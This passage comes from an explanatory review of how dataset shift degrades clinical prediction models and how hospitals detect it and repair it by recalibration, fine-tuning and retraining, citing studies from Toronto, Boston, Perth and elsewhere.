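MMD² = (average similarity of two earlier patients) + (average similarity of two recent patients) − 2 × (average similarity of an earlier and a recent patient)

If the two groups come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.50 within each group but only 0.45 between earlier and recent patients, the result is 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10.

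To interpret that number, the analyst needs to know how large it could be by chance. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) pooled 200 earlier and 200 new X-rays, divided them at random into two groups of 200, and recalculated the discrepancy, repeating this 999 times. It counted the real discrepancy as an alarm if fewer than about 5% of the random divisions gave one as large.

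In black-box shift estimation, the analyst runs the model on both groups of patients and tests whether the distribution of predicted risks differs between them. This reduces dozens of inputs to one number per patient, and changes in inputs that the model hardly uses have little effect on the result. Under a pure prevalence shift, the analyst can also estimate the new prevalence from the outputs, as in the earlier example of estimating a sepsis rate from an alert rate.

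Comparing the distributions of a model's inputs or outputs cannot detect a pure concept shift. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate, while the patients who arrive and their test results stay the same. The distribution of inputs is unchanged, so the distribution of outputs is too, and MMD stays close to 0 for both. But the ratio of observed to expected deaths falls to 0.5. A larger sample or a more sensitive test would not help, because neither distribution has changed.

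Both comparisons can also trigger false alarms. An influx of older patients, for example, changes the inputs and the outputs even if every predicted risk is still right. Some developers instead monitor how much each input contributes to the predictions. Feng and colleagues caution that a change in these contributions shows only that the inputs have changed. An input can contribute more to the model's predictions even as it becomes less predictive of the outcome.

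### How many patients a detector needs

Tests that don't use labels avoid the wait for them, but they still need enough patients. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) measured how many patients these tests need, using 130,486 retinal images from several hospitals in California. Because manufacturers have to monitor medical devices after sale, Koch and colleagues tested whether a manufacturer could detect a change in the mix of patients a device was used on. They simulated this change by drawing the new images from only one subgroup.

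The study's most successful detector was a neural network trained to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it was not trained on, the two sets differ. The table shows how often it detected each change after training on 1,000 images from each set.

| New images come only from | 10 new images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions, such as glaucoma | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
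| Images of merely adequate quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

False alarms stayed near the intended 5%, so the detection rates for women are no better than chance. With 30,000 training images, the detector found that change 79% of the time. The detector needs more data than the column headings show, because it also needs new images for training. To detect the drop in quality with 100 test images, a manufacturer would first have to collect about 1,000 others. A second detector, which compared the outputs of the diagnostic model, needed no new images for training but was less sensitive to most changes.

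Koch and colleagues also measured the diagnostic model's performance in each subgroup, which shows whether the changes mattered. Its sensitivity for retinal disease that needs a referral was 66% in both women and men, so a change in the proportion of women, which was the hardest change to detect, would have done little harm. Among patients with other conditions, overall accuracy was lower than among patients without them (90% versus 94%), but sensitivity was higher (82% versus 58%). An alarm about a change in the proportion of these patients would have been correct, but whether the model had become worse depends on whether it is judged by accuracy or sensitivity.

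Kore and colleagues simulated changes in 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site Canadian hospital system, using a detector that combined the images with the model's outputs. When they increased the share of men, the test never produced a *p*-value below 0.1 with 500 images in each sample, but with 4,000 it became significant at an increase of 40%. The detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but missed increases in those over 65 until they reached 30%, a difference the researchers could not explain. They note that a small provider might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, by which time it may already have the outcomes.

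Detecting a difference between hospitals can take fewer patients. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on heart disease records from hospitals with different patient populations and ways of collecting data. A model was known to perform worse on these records when moved from one hospital to another. They capped the false alarm rate at 10%.

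| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| MMD with a learned measure of similarity | 9% | 12% | 27% |
| Classifier that tells old patients from new | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| D3M, the researchers' own method | 38% | 25% | 69% |

With 10 patients, the first three methods detected the shift hardly more often than they would raise a false alarm. D3M is designed to respond only to harmful changes. It generates many plausible variants of the model's final layer and raises an alarm if they disagree with the model more on new patients than they did on familiar ones. Its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for the 69%. It also uses only inputs, so it cannot detect a treatment that changes the risk without changing the inputs.

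### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested one detector on both kinds of shift. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community, between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network used 91 inputs, including laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

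To choose a detector, the researchers first compared methods on data altered by adding artificial noise and swapping inputs between patients. Black-box shift estimation combined with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) did best. They then trained a model on one group of patients, applied it to another, and tested whether its outputs differed between the groups.

| Change | Shift detected |
|---|---|
| Model from community hospitals applied to academic ones | yes |
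| Model from academic hospitals applied to community ones | no |
| Patients of the other sex | no |
| Patients under 65 | yes, and more so the younger they were |
| Patients admitted from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals | yes |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | no |
| Fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | yes |
| Fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | yes |
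| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | no |
| April 2020, the first wave | yes |

A new version of a laboratory test caused no detectable shift, but changes in how often doctors ordered two other tests, BNP and D-dimer, did. This is consistent with informative missingness. The paper first gives 2015 as the date of the BNP change and 2018 as the date of the D-dimer change, but reverses these dates when it describes the follow-up analysis.

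#### Which shifts were harmful

Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts they detected lowered the AUROC, the AUPRC or both. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the PPV at every level of sensitivity, so, like the PPV, it depends on how common the outcome is. When a model was moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the AUPRC fell by 0.26.

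The drop in laboratory tests reduced the model's performance more in some patient groups than in others. After the fall in either BNP or D-dimer testing, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The fall in BNP testing also coincided with a loss of 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system, and the fall in D-dimer testing with losses of 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because many groups were examined at a single hospital.

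Community models failed in academic hospitals, but academic models transferred well to community hospitals. MMD gives the same result whichever group comes first, so the asymmetry must come largely from the models whose outputs it compared. The researchers suggest that nursing home admissions, which were more common in community hospitals, and differences between the city and its suburbs may contribute. Another possible reason is the amount of data. The academic group had 2.35 times as many encounters from more than twice as many hospitals, so its training data probably included most kinds of patient that a community hospital treats.

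#### What transfer and continual learning recovered

Subasri and colleagues compared several training methods for correcting the institutional shift. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 in both academic and community hospitals. Pretraining on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 in community hospitals. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.04, so these results are too close to rank.

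Fine-tuning a model for the target hospital's type on that hospital's own data helped at six of the seven sites. At the seventh, the best model was trained without one other hospital's data. These two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in a diagnostic group of mainly people receiving palliative care, for whom the model did worst. Fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals steadily worsened performance in academic hospitals.

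For operational shift, the researchers simulated live use from March 2019 to August 2020. Each day they compared patients from the last 14 days with the original patients and retrained the model when the detector found a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings were a *p*-value threshold of 0.01, a test on 1,000 encounters, updates every 120 days, and retraining on 60 days of data. When they trained for longer at each update, the model overfitted to recent patients and lost what it had learned from earlier ones.

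The paper reports that these updates raised the AUROC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. That figure is probably a misprint. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.44 would mean the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, close to chance, but it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups reported for the test years. The updates plausibly improved the AUROC, but by an unknown amount. The paper also describes no separate period for choosing the settings, so the comparison may favour the updated model.

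They do not report how often the detector raised false alarms on the real data. At a threshold of 0.01, a daily test over those 550 days would flag five or six days by chance, and at the usual 0.05, about 27. If each false alarm led to retraining, the hospital would be changing a working model for no reason.

### Whether the alarms track performance

The Toronto study found that its alarms coincided with worse performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, tested this link directly with 239,246 admissions to the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV, 2.9% of which ended in death. They trained models on each year's data from 2008 to 2019 to predict death from demographic data and groups of diagnosis and procedure codes, then tested them on each of the other years.

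The study then grouped the years in two ways. The first grouping used only the distribution of the inputs and split the years into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. The second used the models' performance, and for the random forest's sensitivity the split was 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. These two groupings differed only in where they placed 2014, and a statistical test found an association between them (*p* = 0.02). Most other measures gave similar results.

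This is weaker evidence than the *p*-value suggests. Both groupings reflect one event, the 2015 switch to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. The test treats the 12 years as independent observations, so any two quantities that each changed once, at about the same time, would appear significantly associated. The dates were also uncertain by up to a year, although the main conclusions held when the researchers used the original three-year periods. The study supports using input data to find a major change in coding, but it can't establish that smaller changes in inputs predict smaller losses.

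In other studies, detectors raised alarms when the model had lost little or no performance. Kore and colleagues' detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 in the X-rays, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC over 14 findings stayed stable. They see this as an argument for monitoring inputs, because an average can hide a decline for one disease, but the change could equally have been harmless. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of patients on general medical wards, a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance in later years. D3M raised few alarms over that period, while the comparison methods raised more.

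Badea and colleagues tested shift detectors on deliberately harmless changes. The neural networks they studied convert an X-ray into 1,024 numbers, from which a final layer calculates the predictions. Some combinations of changes in those numbers cancel out in the final layer, and the researchers made six that left every prediction the same. A detector that monitored a summary of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm for all six, while one that monitored the predictions raised none.

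They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and tested two networks on each. The first detector raised an alarm in 97% of these 60 cases and the second in 52%. Without alteration, each detector raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests. Many alarms did not correspond to harm, since one measure of calibration improved in 22 of the 60 cases.

The detector based on the average predicted probability raised fewer alarms and best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, but changes in the internal numbers better predicted the loss in AUROC. The two networks had AUROCs of only 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, below the researchers' standard of 0.75. Two better networks showed the same separation between harmless changes and changes in the predictions.

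The size of a difference in the data between hospitals is also a poor guide to the loss of performance, as Singh and colleagues found in American intensive care units. For a model already in use, Kore and colleagues propose treating an alarm as a reason to collect outcomes and test the model again, so that the hospital doesn't have to label every case. Missing and late data accompanied worse calibration in Kopanitsa's four systems, so counts of them could also be used to decide when to retest. Since a pure concept shift triggers none of these alarms, the hospital would still have to check some outcomes at regular intervals.

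## Tests of methods for preventing or repairing the damage

Developers can try to prevent dataset shift from harming a model's performance by training the model to work in hospitals and years not represented in its training data. If that fails, a hospital can repair the model with its own data. Researchers have tested both approaches and had more success with repair.

### Training on several hospitals

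The simplest precaution is to train the model on data from more hospitals, because a pattern that holds in several hospitals is more likely to hold in a new one. Pooling data helped moderately in the Toronto wards and in the four intensive care databases. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that developers who pool data standardise how hospitals define and measure each input, and consider including a characteristic of the hospital, such as whether it is a specialist centre. The model can then give similar patients different risks in different types of hospital. This can fail if hospital type is a proxy for something else, as happened with the pneumonia networks that learned to recognise Mount Sinai's X-rays.

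### Dropping unstable inputs

Developers can also leave out inputs that are likely to change, such as the timing of tests. Lasko and colleagues object that removing any input that provides information the others don't makes a model less accurate. They argue that clinical practice makes nearly every recorded input unstable, so removing them all could be disastrous.

The invented lactate example illustrates the trade-off. A model that uses only whether a patient had a lactate test predicts sepsis with an AUROC of 0.87 at the first hospital, but greatly overestimates the risk at a hospital that tests everyone. Without this input, the model would give every patient a risk of 5%, which is right on average at both hospitals, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

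Lasko and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy real models lose when unstable inputs are dropped, and some of that loss may be acceptable. Some of the first Epic model's apparent accuracy came from antibiotic orders, which doctors write once they already suspect sepsis. Dropping such an input lowers the AUROC but loses few useful warnings. Developers can also stabilise an input instead of dropping it. The Michigan infection team replaced medication orders with records of the doses patients received, and experts in Boston grouped old and new codes for the same measurement.

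Dropping inputs may not make a model more stable. When Kolla and colleagues refitted the American veterans' risk score without the inputs they suspected of causing drift, the drift did not shrink.

Lasko and colleagues propose keeping the unstable inputs and dividing the model in two, as in the retinal example. A "process model", retrained at each hospital, would infer the patient's condition from the local records, and a "disease model", shared by all hospitals, would predict the outcome from that condition. As an early step toward this, Lasko and Mesa extracted 2,000 hidden variables from a large set of health records and used them to predict liver transplants ten years ahead. The strongest predictors matched the leading causes of liver cancer in the correct order. This suggests that the variables correspond to real causes of disease, but it does not show that the disease model would work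 at a second hospital.

### Algorithms that search for stable patterns

Domain generalisation methods search for stable patterns automatically. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, regardless of hospital or year. Some domain generalisation methods also penalise a neural network if its internal summaries of patients differ between hospitals or years. Another method gives extra weight to the hospital or year with the largest errors. Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses patients from the new setting, whose outcomes are still unknown, and matches the training patients to them.

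Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested how well five domain generalization and adaptation algorithms handled change over time. They divided intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV into four periods between 2008 and 2019. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted death within a week, sepsis within a week, a stay of more than three days, and the start of mechanical ventilation within a day.

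Performance fell most for sepsis prediction. Among patients from 2017–2019, a network trained on data from 2008–2010 had an AUROC 0.090 lower (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101) than a network trained on data from 2017–2019. In a group of 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the older network would miss about one more case than expected from its original test.

The researchers then trained networks on all the data from 2008 to 2016, with and without the special algorithms, and tested them on data from 2017–2019. The AUROCs differed from those of ordinary training by between −0.003 and 0.050. The largest difference is not negligible, but some of the special models did significantly better than ordinary ones and others significantly worse. Guo and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had not made models more robust. Tuning mostly selected settings at which the algorithms had little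 effect, and stronger settings did not help. Adaptation with 1,500 unlabelled patients from the new period worked no better than with 100.

Training on newer data helped more reliably, except in predicting death and ventilation. A network trained only on data from 2017–2019 had an AUROC up to 0.071 higher than one trained on data from 2008–2016, even though it had fewer than half as many training patients.

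The results between hospitals were also mixed. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared ordinary training with five algorithms, two of which Guo and colleagues had also used. One of the five raised the AUROC for kidney injury at the Swiss hospital from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. A hospital without data on its own patients' outcomes could not tell whether to expect an improvement or a decline.

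*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) reports more favourable results for adaptation. It tested institutional shift by moving models between regions of eICU. It tested operational shift in OCHIN, an American network of community clinics, by training on patients from 2012 to 2021 and testing on later ones. In both tests, models without adaptation did substantially worse than models trained on the target data. Most adaptation methods recovered some of the difference, but the two simplest gained very little. Methods that match only inputs cannot correct a pure concept shift.

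### Models pretrained on large sets of health records

A pretrained model, often called a foundation model, learns general patterns without being given an outcome to predict. A hospital then needs its own outcome data only to train a small predictor on top. Guo, Fries and colleagues (*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, 2024) tested a public model that Stanford had pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients. They applied it to patients at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and to the Boston patients in MIMIC-IV. The table gives the average AUROC over eight tasks, including predicting death, readmission and abnormal blood results.

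| Model | SickKids | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model as supplied, with a local predictor | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model after further pretraining on local records, with a local predictor | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the models in the last row were significantly better than the boosted trees. Those models did about as well as models pretrained from scratch on local records, but needed 60% to 90% fewer local patients for pretraining. The boosted trees were still best at predicting long stays at both hospitals, perhaps because length of stay depends heavily on local practice.

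With further pretraining, 128 labelled patients per task were enough to match trees trained on all the local data. Half of those patients had the outcome, so a hospital would have to wait for many more than 128 admissions when the outcome is rare. At SickKids, where 0.6% of patients died in hospital, it would take about 11,000 admissions to collect 64 deaths.

The benefit was smaller in *SLICES* (2026), which compared networks pretrained on another intensive care database, on the target database, or not at all. For deaths in hospital in eICU, the AUPRCs were 0.485, 0.495 and 0.474, respectively. For kidney injury, the network with no pretraining did best, with 0.554 against 0.532 and 0.519 for the other two. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* cautions that a pretrained model reflects the diseases, guidelines and treatments of the place that supplied its data. Pretraining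 makes local training less demanding, but these experiments do not show that a hospital can skip local training.

### Repairs that use local data

The table lists the repairs roughly in order of the local data they need, except for switching off, which needs none.

| Repair | What it requires | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New alert threshold | enough cases to measure sensitivity | too many or too few alerts | wrong risks or poor ranking |
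| Recalibration | outcomes to estimate one or two numbers | risks that are too high, too low or too extreme overall | poor ranking, or opposite errors in different groups |
| Refitting | outcomes to estimate every coefficient again | changed relationships between the same inputs and the outcome | uninformative or missing inputs |
| Fine-tuning | outcomes and access to the model's internal weights | the same, often with less data than a new model needs | uninformative or missing inputs |
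| Retraining from scratch | usually the most outcomes | all of the above, and new inputs or a new outcome definition | an outcome that is hard to predict from any recorded data |
| Switching off | no outcomes | false alerts | the loss of correct alerts |

#### A new threshold

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared three ways of adopting another hospital's model. They trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients at four English hospital trusts and set each network's threshold to catch 85% of cases. They then moved each network to the other trusts, which processed their data independently, as they would in practice. The table gives averages at each receiving trust.

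| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, model unchanged | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, new threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, fine-tuned | 81% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| AUROC, model unchanged or new threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, trained locally | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |

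Setting a new threshold recovered about as much sensitivity as fine-tuning did, and a hospital can do it without access to the model's internals. The new threshold left the AUROC unchanged, so any extra cases detected came with extra false alerts.

The hospital still needs enough cases to choose the threshold well. If it measures a sensitivity of 85%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 50 cases and about 5 with 200.

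#### Recalibration

Recalibration converts each old risk into a new one with the formula

logit(new risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(old risk)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The hospital estimates *a* and *b* from its own patients' outcomes. If all the risks are too high by the same factor in the odds, it can fix *b* at 1 and estimate only *a*. If they are also too extreme, it estimates both. With *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.7, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 12%, 50% becomes 38%, and 90% becomes 74%.

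Recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as *b* is positive, so if an alert only compares a score with a threshold, changing the threshold can achieve the same result. Recalibration matters when clinicians read the risk itself, or when a hospital adds up patients' risks to plan its beds.

A hospital that knows only how common the outcome is can use the prior-odds correction. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) offers this correction in a web application that predicts antibiotic resistance, where users can enter their hospital's resistance rate. It tested the correction first by leaving out each of four academic sites in turn, and then by resampling patients to create larger differences in prevalence. The resampling kept the distribution of scores unchanged within the resistant infections and within the susceptible ones. This second test therefore assumes that hospitals differ only in prevalence,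 and it cannot show whether that is true of real hospitals.

Calls to recalibrate to "local needs" also don't specify what counts as local. *Against reflexive recalibration* points out that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. A single correction for a whole country could therefore be wrong for most of its hospitals, but each hospital may have too little data for its own correction. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examines this problem at one academic hospital and two mainly rural satellite hospitals in Tennessee, and proposes supplementing the small hospitals' records with additional data.

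#### Refitting

Refitting re-estimates every coefficient, so it can correct changes in individual inputs that recalibration cannot, but it can make the model worse if the hospital has too few cases. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* compared updates based on 250 to 4,000 new responses. Refitting on 250 responses, which included only about 19 to 27 suicide attempts, lowered the AUROC by around 0.04 in all four survey years and also worsened the Brier score. The data came from surveys of adolescents, not hospital records, but a small hospital would have the same shortage of cases.

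Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found only 15 clinical studies that had tried to repair the effects of change over time. Calibration had deteriorated in all 11 studies that measured it, and discrimination (the ranking of patients) had deteriorated in 3 of 12. Twelve of the 15 studies refitted models and seven recalibrated them. The repairs generally preserved calibration, but some did not preserve discrimination.

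Refitting improved calibration in five studies, but often no more than recalibration did. Bayesian updating, which adjusts the coefficients gradually as new patients arrive, did no better than recalibration. The best form of recalibration depended on the amount of new data, the complexity of the model and the cause of the shift.

Evidence on how to restore discrimination is limited because all three studies that found a loss of discrimination used data from the same Boston hospital. In two of them, the hospital's change of record system caused the loss. Grouping the codes by hand reduced it, but a statistical method that compresses many inputs into fewer did not help. Thirteen of the 15 studies used logistic regression, so the review provides little evidence on how to repair neural networks.

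One method in the review automatically compares leaving the model unchanged, recalibrating it and refitting it on the new data, then selects the simplest option whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from that of the more complex ones. It tended to select more extensive updates when calibration had deteriorated further or when more data were available.

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights and adjusts them to local patients. At the four trusts Yang and colleagues studied, it raised the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.020. The fine-tuned model stayed slightly below a locally trained model at three trusts but was slightly above it in Bedfordshire, perhaps because Bedfordshire had only 1,177 patients while each of the others had more than 10,000. The uncertainty for Bedfordshire is wide, however. Networks first trained there also did worst after fine-tuning elsewhere,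 so a small hospital seems to benefit more from receiving models than from supplying them.

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* similarly suggests that a hospital could use a few months of its own records to adapt another hospital's sepsis model and come close to the performance of a local one.

The choice between adapting an existing model and training a new one depends on the outcome being predicted. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends adapting a Boston model to predict death in intensive care, but training a new model to predict discharge. For discharge, a model trained from scratch on local data scored 0.823 in Amsterdam, compared with 0.815 for one adapted from the Boston model. The corresponding scores were 0.716 and 0.698 in eICU, and 0.759 and 0.734 in Switzerland.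 The researchers explain that discharge depends on free beds and unit policy as well as on the patient's health.

Fine-tuning can also erase what a model learned earlier. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by changing the weights in small steps. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to community hospitals made it steadily worse in academic ones. This is a problem for a network that shares one model, but not for a hospital that uses only its own copy.

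#### How often to update

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared nine retraining schedules with an unchanged model, using 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. The model predicted at triage whether a child would be admitted. They simulated five years of use, from mid-2019 to mid-2024. They added up the children's predicted risks each day to estimate how many beds the hospital would need. The "bed error" was the average difference between this estimate and the number of beds actually needed, which was about 38 a day.

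| Retraining | AUROC | Bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.5 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.9 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Without retraining, the model's bed error rose from 2.7 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, when it exceeded a quarter of daily admissions, while its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and needed a quarter of the computing. Retraining every two years gave a slightly lower bed error than retraining every year, so when a model is updated relative to a change can matter as much as how often it is updated.

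The hospital could retrain weekly because it learned within hours whether each child was admitted. A model that predicts death within 90 days could be retrained weekly only on patients seen at least 90 days earlier. Williams and colleagues did not test recalibration alone. Monthly recalibration might have prevented much of the damage, which was mainly to the accuracy of the predicted risks.

Hospitals can also wait to update a model until monitoring finds a problem. *Emerging algorithmic bias* applied this approach to three models of surgical outcomes between 2014 and 2023. The death model was recalibrated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Calibration stabilised in the death and pneumonia models, but their accuracy did not recover. Both calibration and accuracy recovered in the readmission model. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data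 When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a similar study of kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which retraining the model once and recalibrating it twice over six years corrected it when it would otherwise have overpredicted risk.

### The REVAFT procedure

Hellmeier and colleagues combine local testing and fine-tuning in REVAFT, short for "repeating validation and fine-tuning". It has five steps:

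1. Developers validate a base model on at least one external group of patients who represent its intended use.
2. The manufacturer has the model certified as a medical device and adds a process for later fine-tuning to its quality management system.
3. Each hospital tests the model on its own historical data to look for institutional shift.
4. The manufacturer fine-tunes the model for that hospital whenever this is feasible.
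5. The hospital and the manufacturer repeat the testing and fine-tuning during use, and reassess each time whether regulations still permit the model's use.

Three things trigger a new round of checks. The first is a fixed schedule, with frequent checks at first and fewer later if the hospital proves stable. The second is a specific event that clinicians report to the manufacturer, such as a safety incident or a new procedure. The third is an alarm from continuous monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs, or of its performance if outcomes arrive automatically.

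The hospital can test the model without the manufacturer's help, but according to Hellmeier and colleagues only the manufacturer has the technical access needed to change it. The procedure therefore keeps the manufacturer involved for as long as a hospital uses the model. All four authors work for or hold equity in x-cardiac, a company in Berlin. Three are named as inventors on the company's patent application, which covers parts of the procedure for certain prognostic uses.

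They offer no experiment supporting REVAFT as a whole. Their main example is the first Epic model, whose problems they believe local validation and fine-tuning might have reduced. The tests of fine-tuning at English trusts and Toronto hospitals support step 4, and the Perth simulation supports repeated updates. But the performance of the fine-tuned second version of the Epic model still varied widely between health systems. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate it locally.

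REVAFT is designed to work without anyone finding the cause of a decline. This lets it respond to problems the developers never foresaw, but it could also adapt a model to a fault that someone should have fixed. If a software update stops laboratory results from reaching the model, fine-tuning would adjust the model to work without them, and its predictions would be wrong again once the results returned. Checking the data pipeline before step 4 would avoid this.

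The procedure also works only if the hospital can obtain true outcomes with reasonable effort, and rare outcomes may provide too few cases. Hellmeier and colleagues acknowledge that earlier alerts may have changed the outcomes used for fine-tuning. Whether an update requires new certification depends on the regulator.

### Local validation or one broadly validated model

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue for local testing without prescribing a particular procedure. They argue that researchers choose external datasets for their availability, not because the data resemble those of the hospitals that will use the model. A good result on such a dataset does not guarantee good performance elsewhere or later. It is also weak evidence that the model will be useful, since staff in different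 hospitals respond differently to the same alert.

They also question whether a model should work everywhere. If one predicted readmission equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how, given the differences in patients, care and records. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past data, run it silently, fine-tune it on the data collected during the silent run, and repeat the tests while the model is in use.

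Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever truly validated, but they want more external validation, across many places and periods, to measure how much performance varies. They also question journals that require a single external validation with every new model, because this encourages researchers to report one favourable setting.

Van Calster and colleagues disagree with Youssef and colleagues' article less in practice than its title suggests. They also recommend that a hospital validate a model locally before using it, then monitor and update it. They concede that even good results from tens of locations would not guarantee success at the next one.

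The case for broad validation is strongest where local data are scarce. Rules of thumb recommend 100 to 200 cases for a validation study. A hospital needs 2,000 to 4,000 patients to reach that number if 5% of them have the outcome, and ten times as many if 0.5% do. A small hospital may never have enough recent cases, and results from many similar hospitals would then be its best guide.

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a readmission model that three Dutch hospitals use, each in a version based on its own data, and notes that local implementation is slow and expensive. Broad validation is therefore useful for choosing a model and for knowing how badly it might fail, but only a local test can measure how it performs in a particular hospital.

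### New hospitals, gradual change and sudden shocks

A hospital that adopts a model developed elsewhere can usually adapt it once, before using it in patient care. It has years of records with known outcomes, so it can compare a new threshold, recalibration, fine-tuning and a new model trained locally on the same past patients, then choose the simplest option that works. Gradual change within a hospital requires repeated updates, each based on less new data. In the surgical and catheterisation studies, most of these updates were recalibrations.

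Some changes are announced in advance, so a hospital can prepare for them as it would for a new model. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that a team of clinicians and technical staff watch for such changes and, for example, match old codes to new ones before a software update. They would combine this with stable design, automatic monitoring and reports from users. They treat user reports as a last resort, because by the time users report a problem, the model may have harmed patients and lost the trust of staff.

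A sudden shock leaves no time to prepare and little data to learn from. Suppose a hospital admits 200 patients a week, of whom 5% develop sepsis. It will see about 25 cases in two and a half weeks. For a rare outcome, the standard error of the recalibration intercept is roughly

1 / √(number of cases) = 1 / √25 = 0.2

The margin of error is then about 0.4 on the log-odds scale, or a factor of 1.5 in the odds. The hospital could recognise and partly correct a doubling of the odds, but not a 20% change. It would have to wait 10 to 20 weeks to collect 100 to 200 cases, but Michigan's nurses had too many alerts within four weeks.

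Old data may be misleading after such a break. According to Guo and colleagues' 2021 review, refitting on the previous year's data protected models from a loss of discrimination after Boston's change of record system. However, a hospital that discards its old data has fewer cases for fitting a model. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) proposes a method for this situation. Its developers designed simulations with 15 periods of gradual drift, a sudden shift like a change of coding system, and limited current data, and planned tests on suicide risk at two American health systems.

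A sudden change in conditions does not always make a model less accurate. In Perth, daily visits fell from 169 to 128 at the start of the pandemic, but the weekly retrained model's error in predicting beds also fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0. Its worst quarter was in mid-2021, when the number of visits varied most from day to day and the error reached 5.0 despite weekly retraining.

If alerts suddenly surge, the hospital can first check whether the data pipeline is working. If it is, raising the alert threshold will immediately reduce the number of alerts but cause more missed cases. If staff still cannot cope, the hospital can hide the alerts and keep the model running silently. This lets it collect the scores and outcomes needed to recalibrate the model or to decide that the alerts should stay off.

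## Simulations of models that alter their own data

A model can cause operational shift. A useful alert prompts treatment, the treatment prevents the predicted outcome, and the hospital's records then show a patient who had high-risk inputs but stayed well. The risk for those inputs has fallen, which is concept shift. A detector that compares only inputs or predicted risks will miss it.

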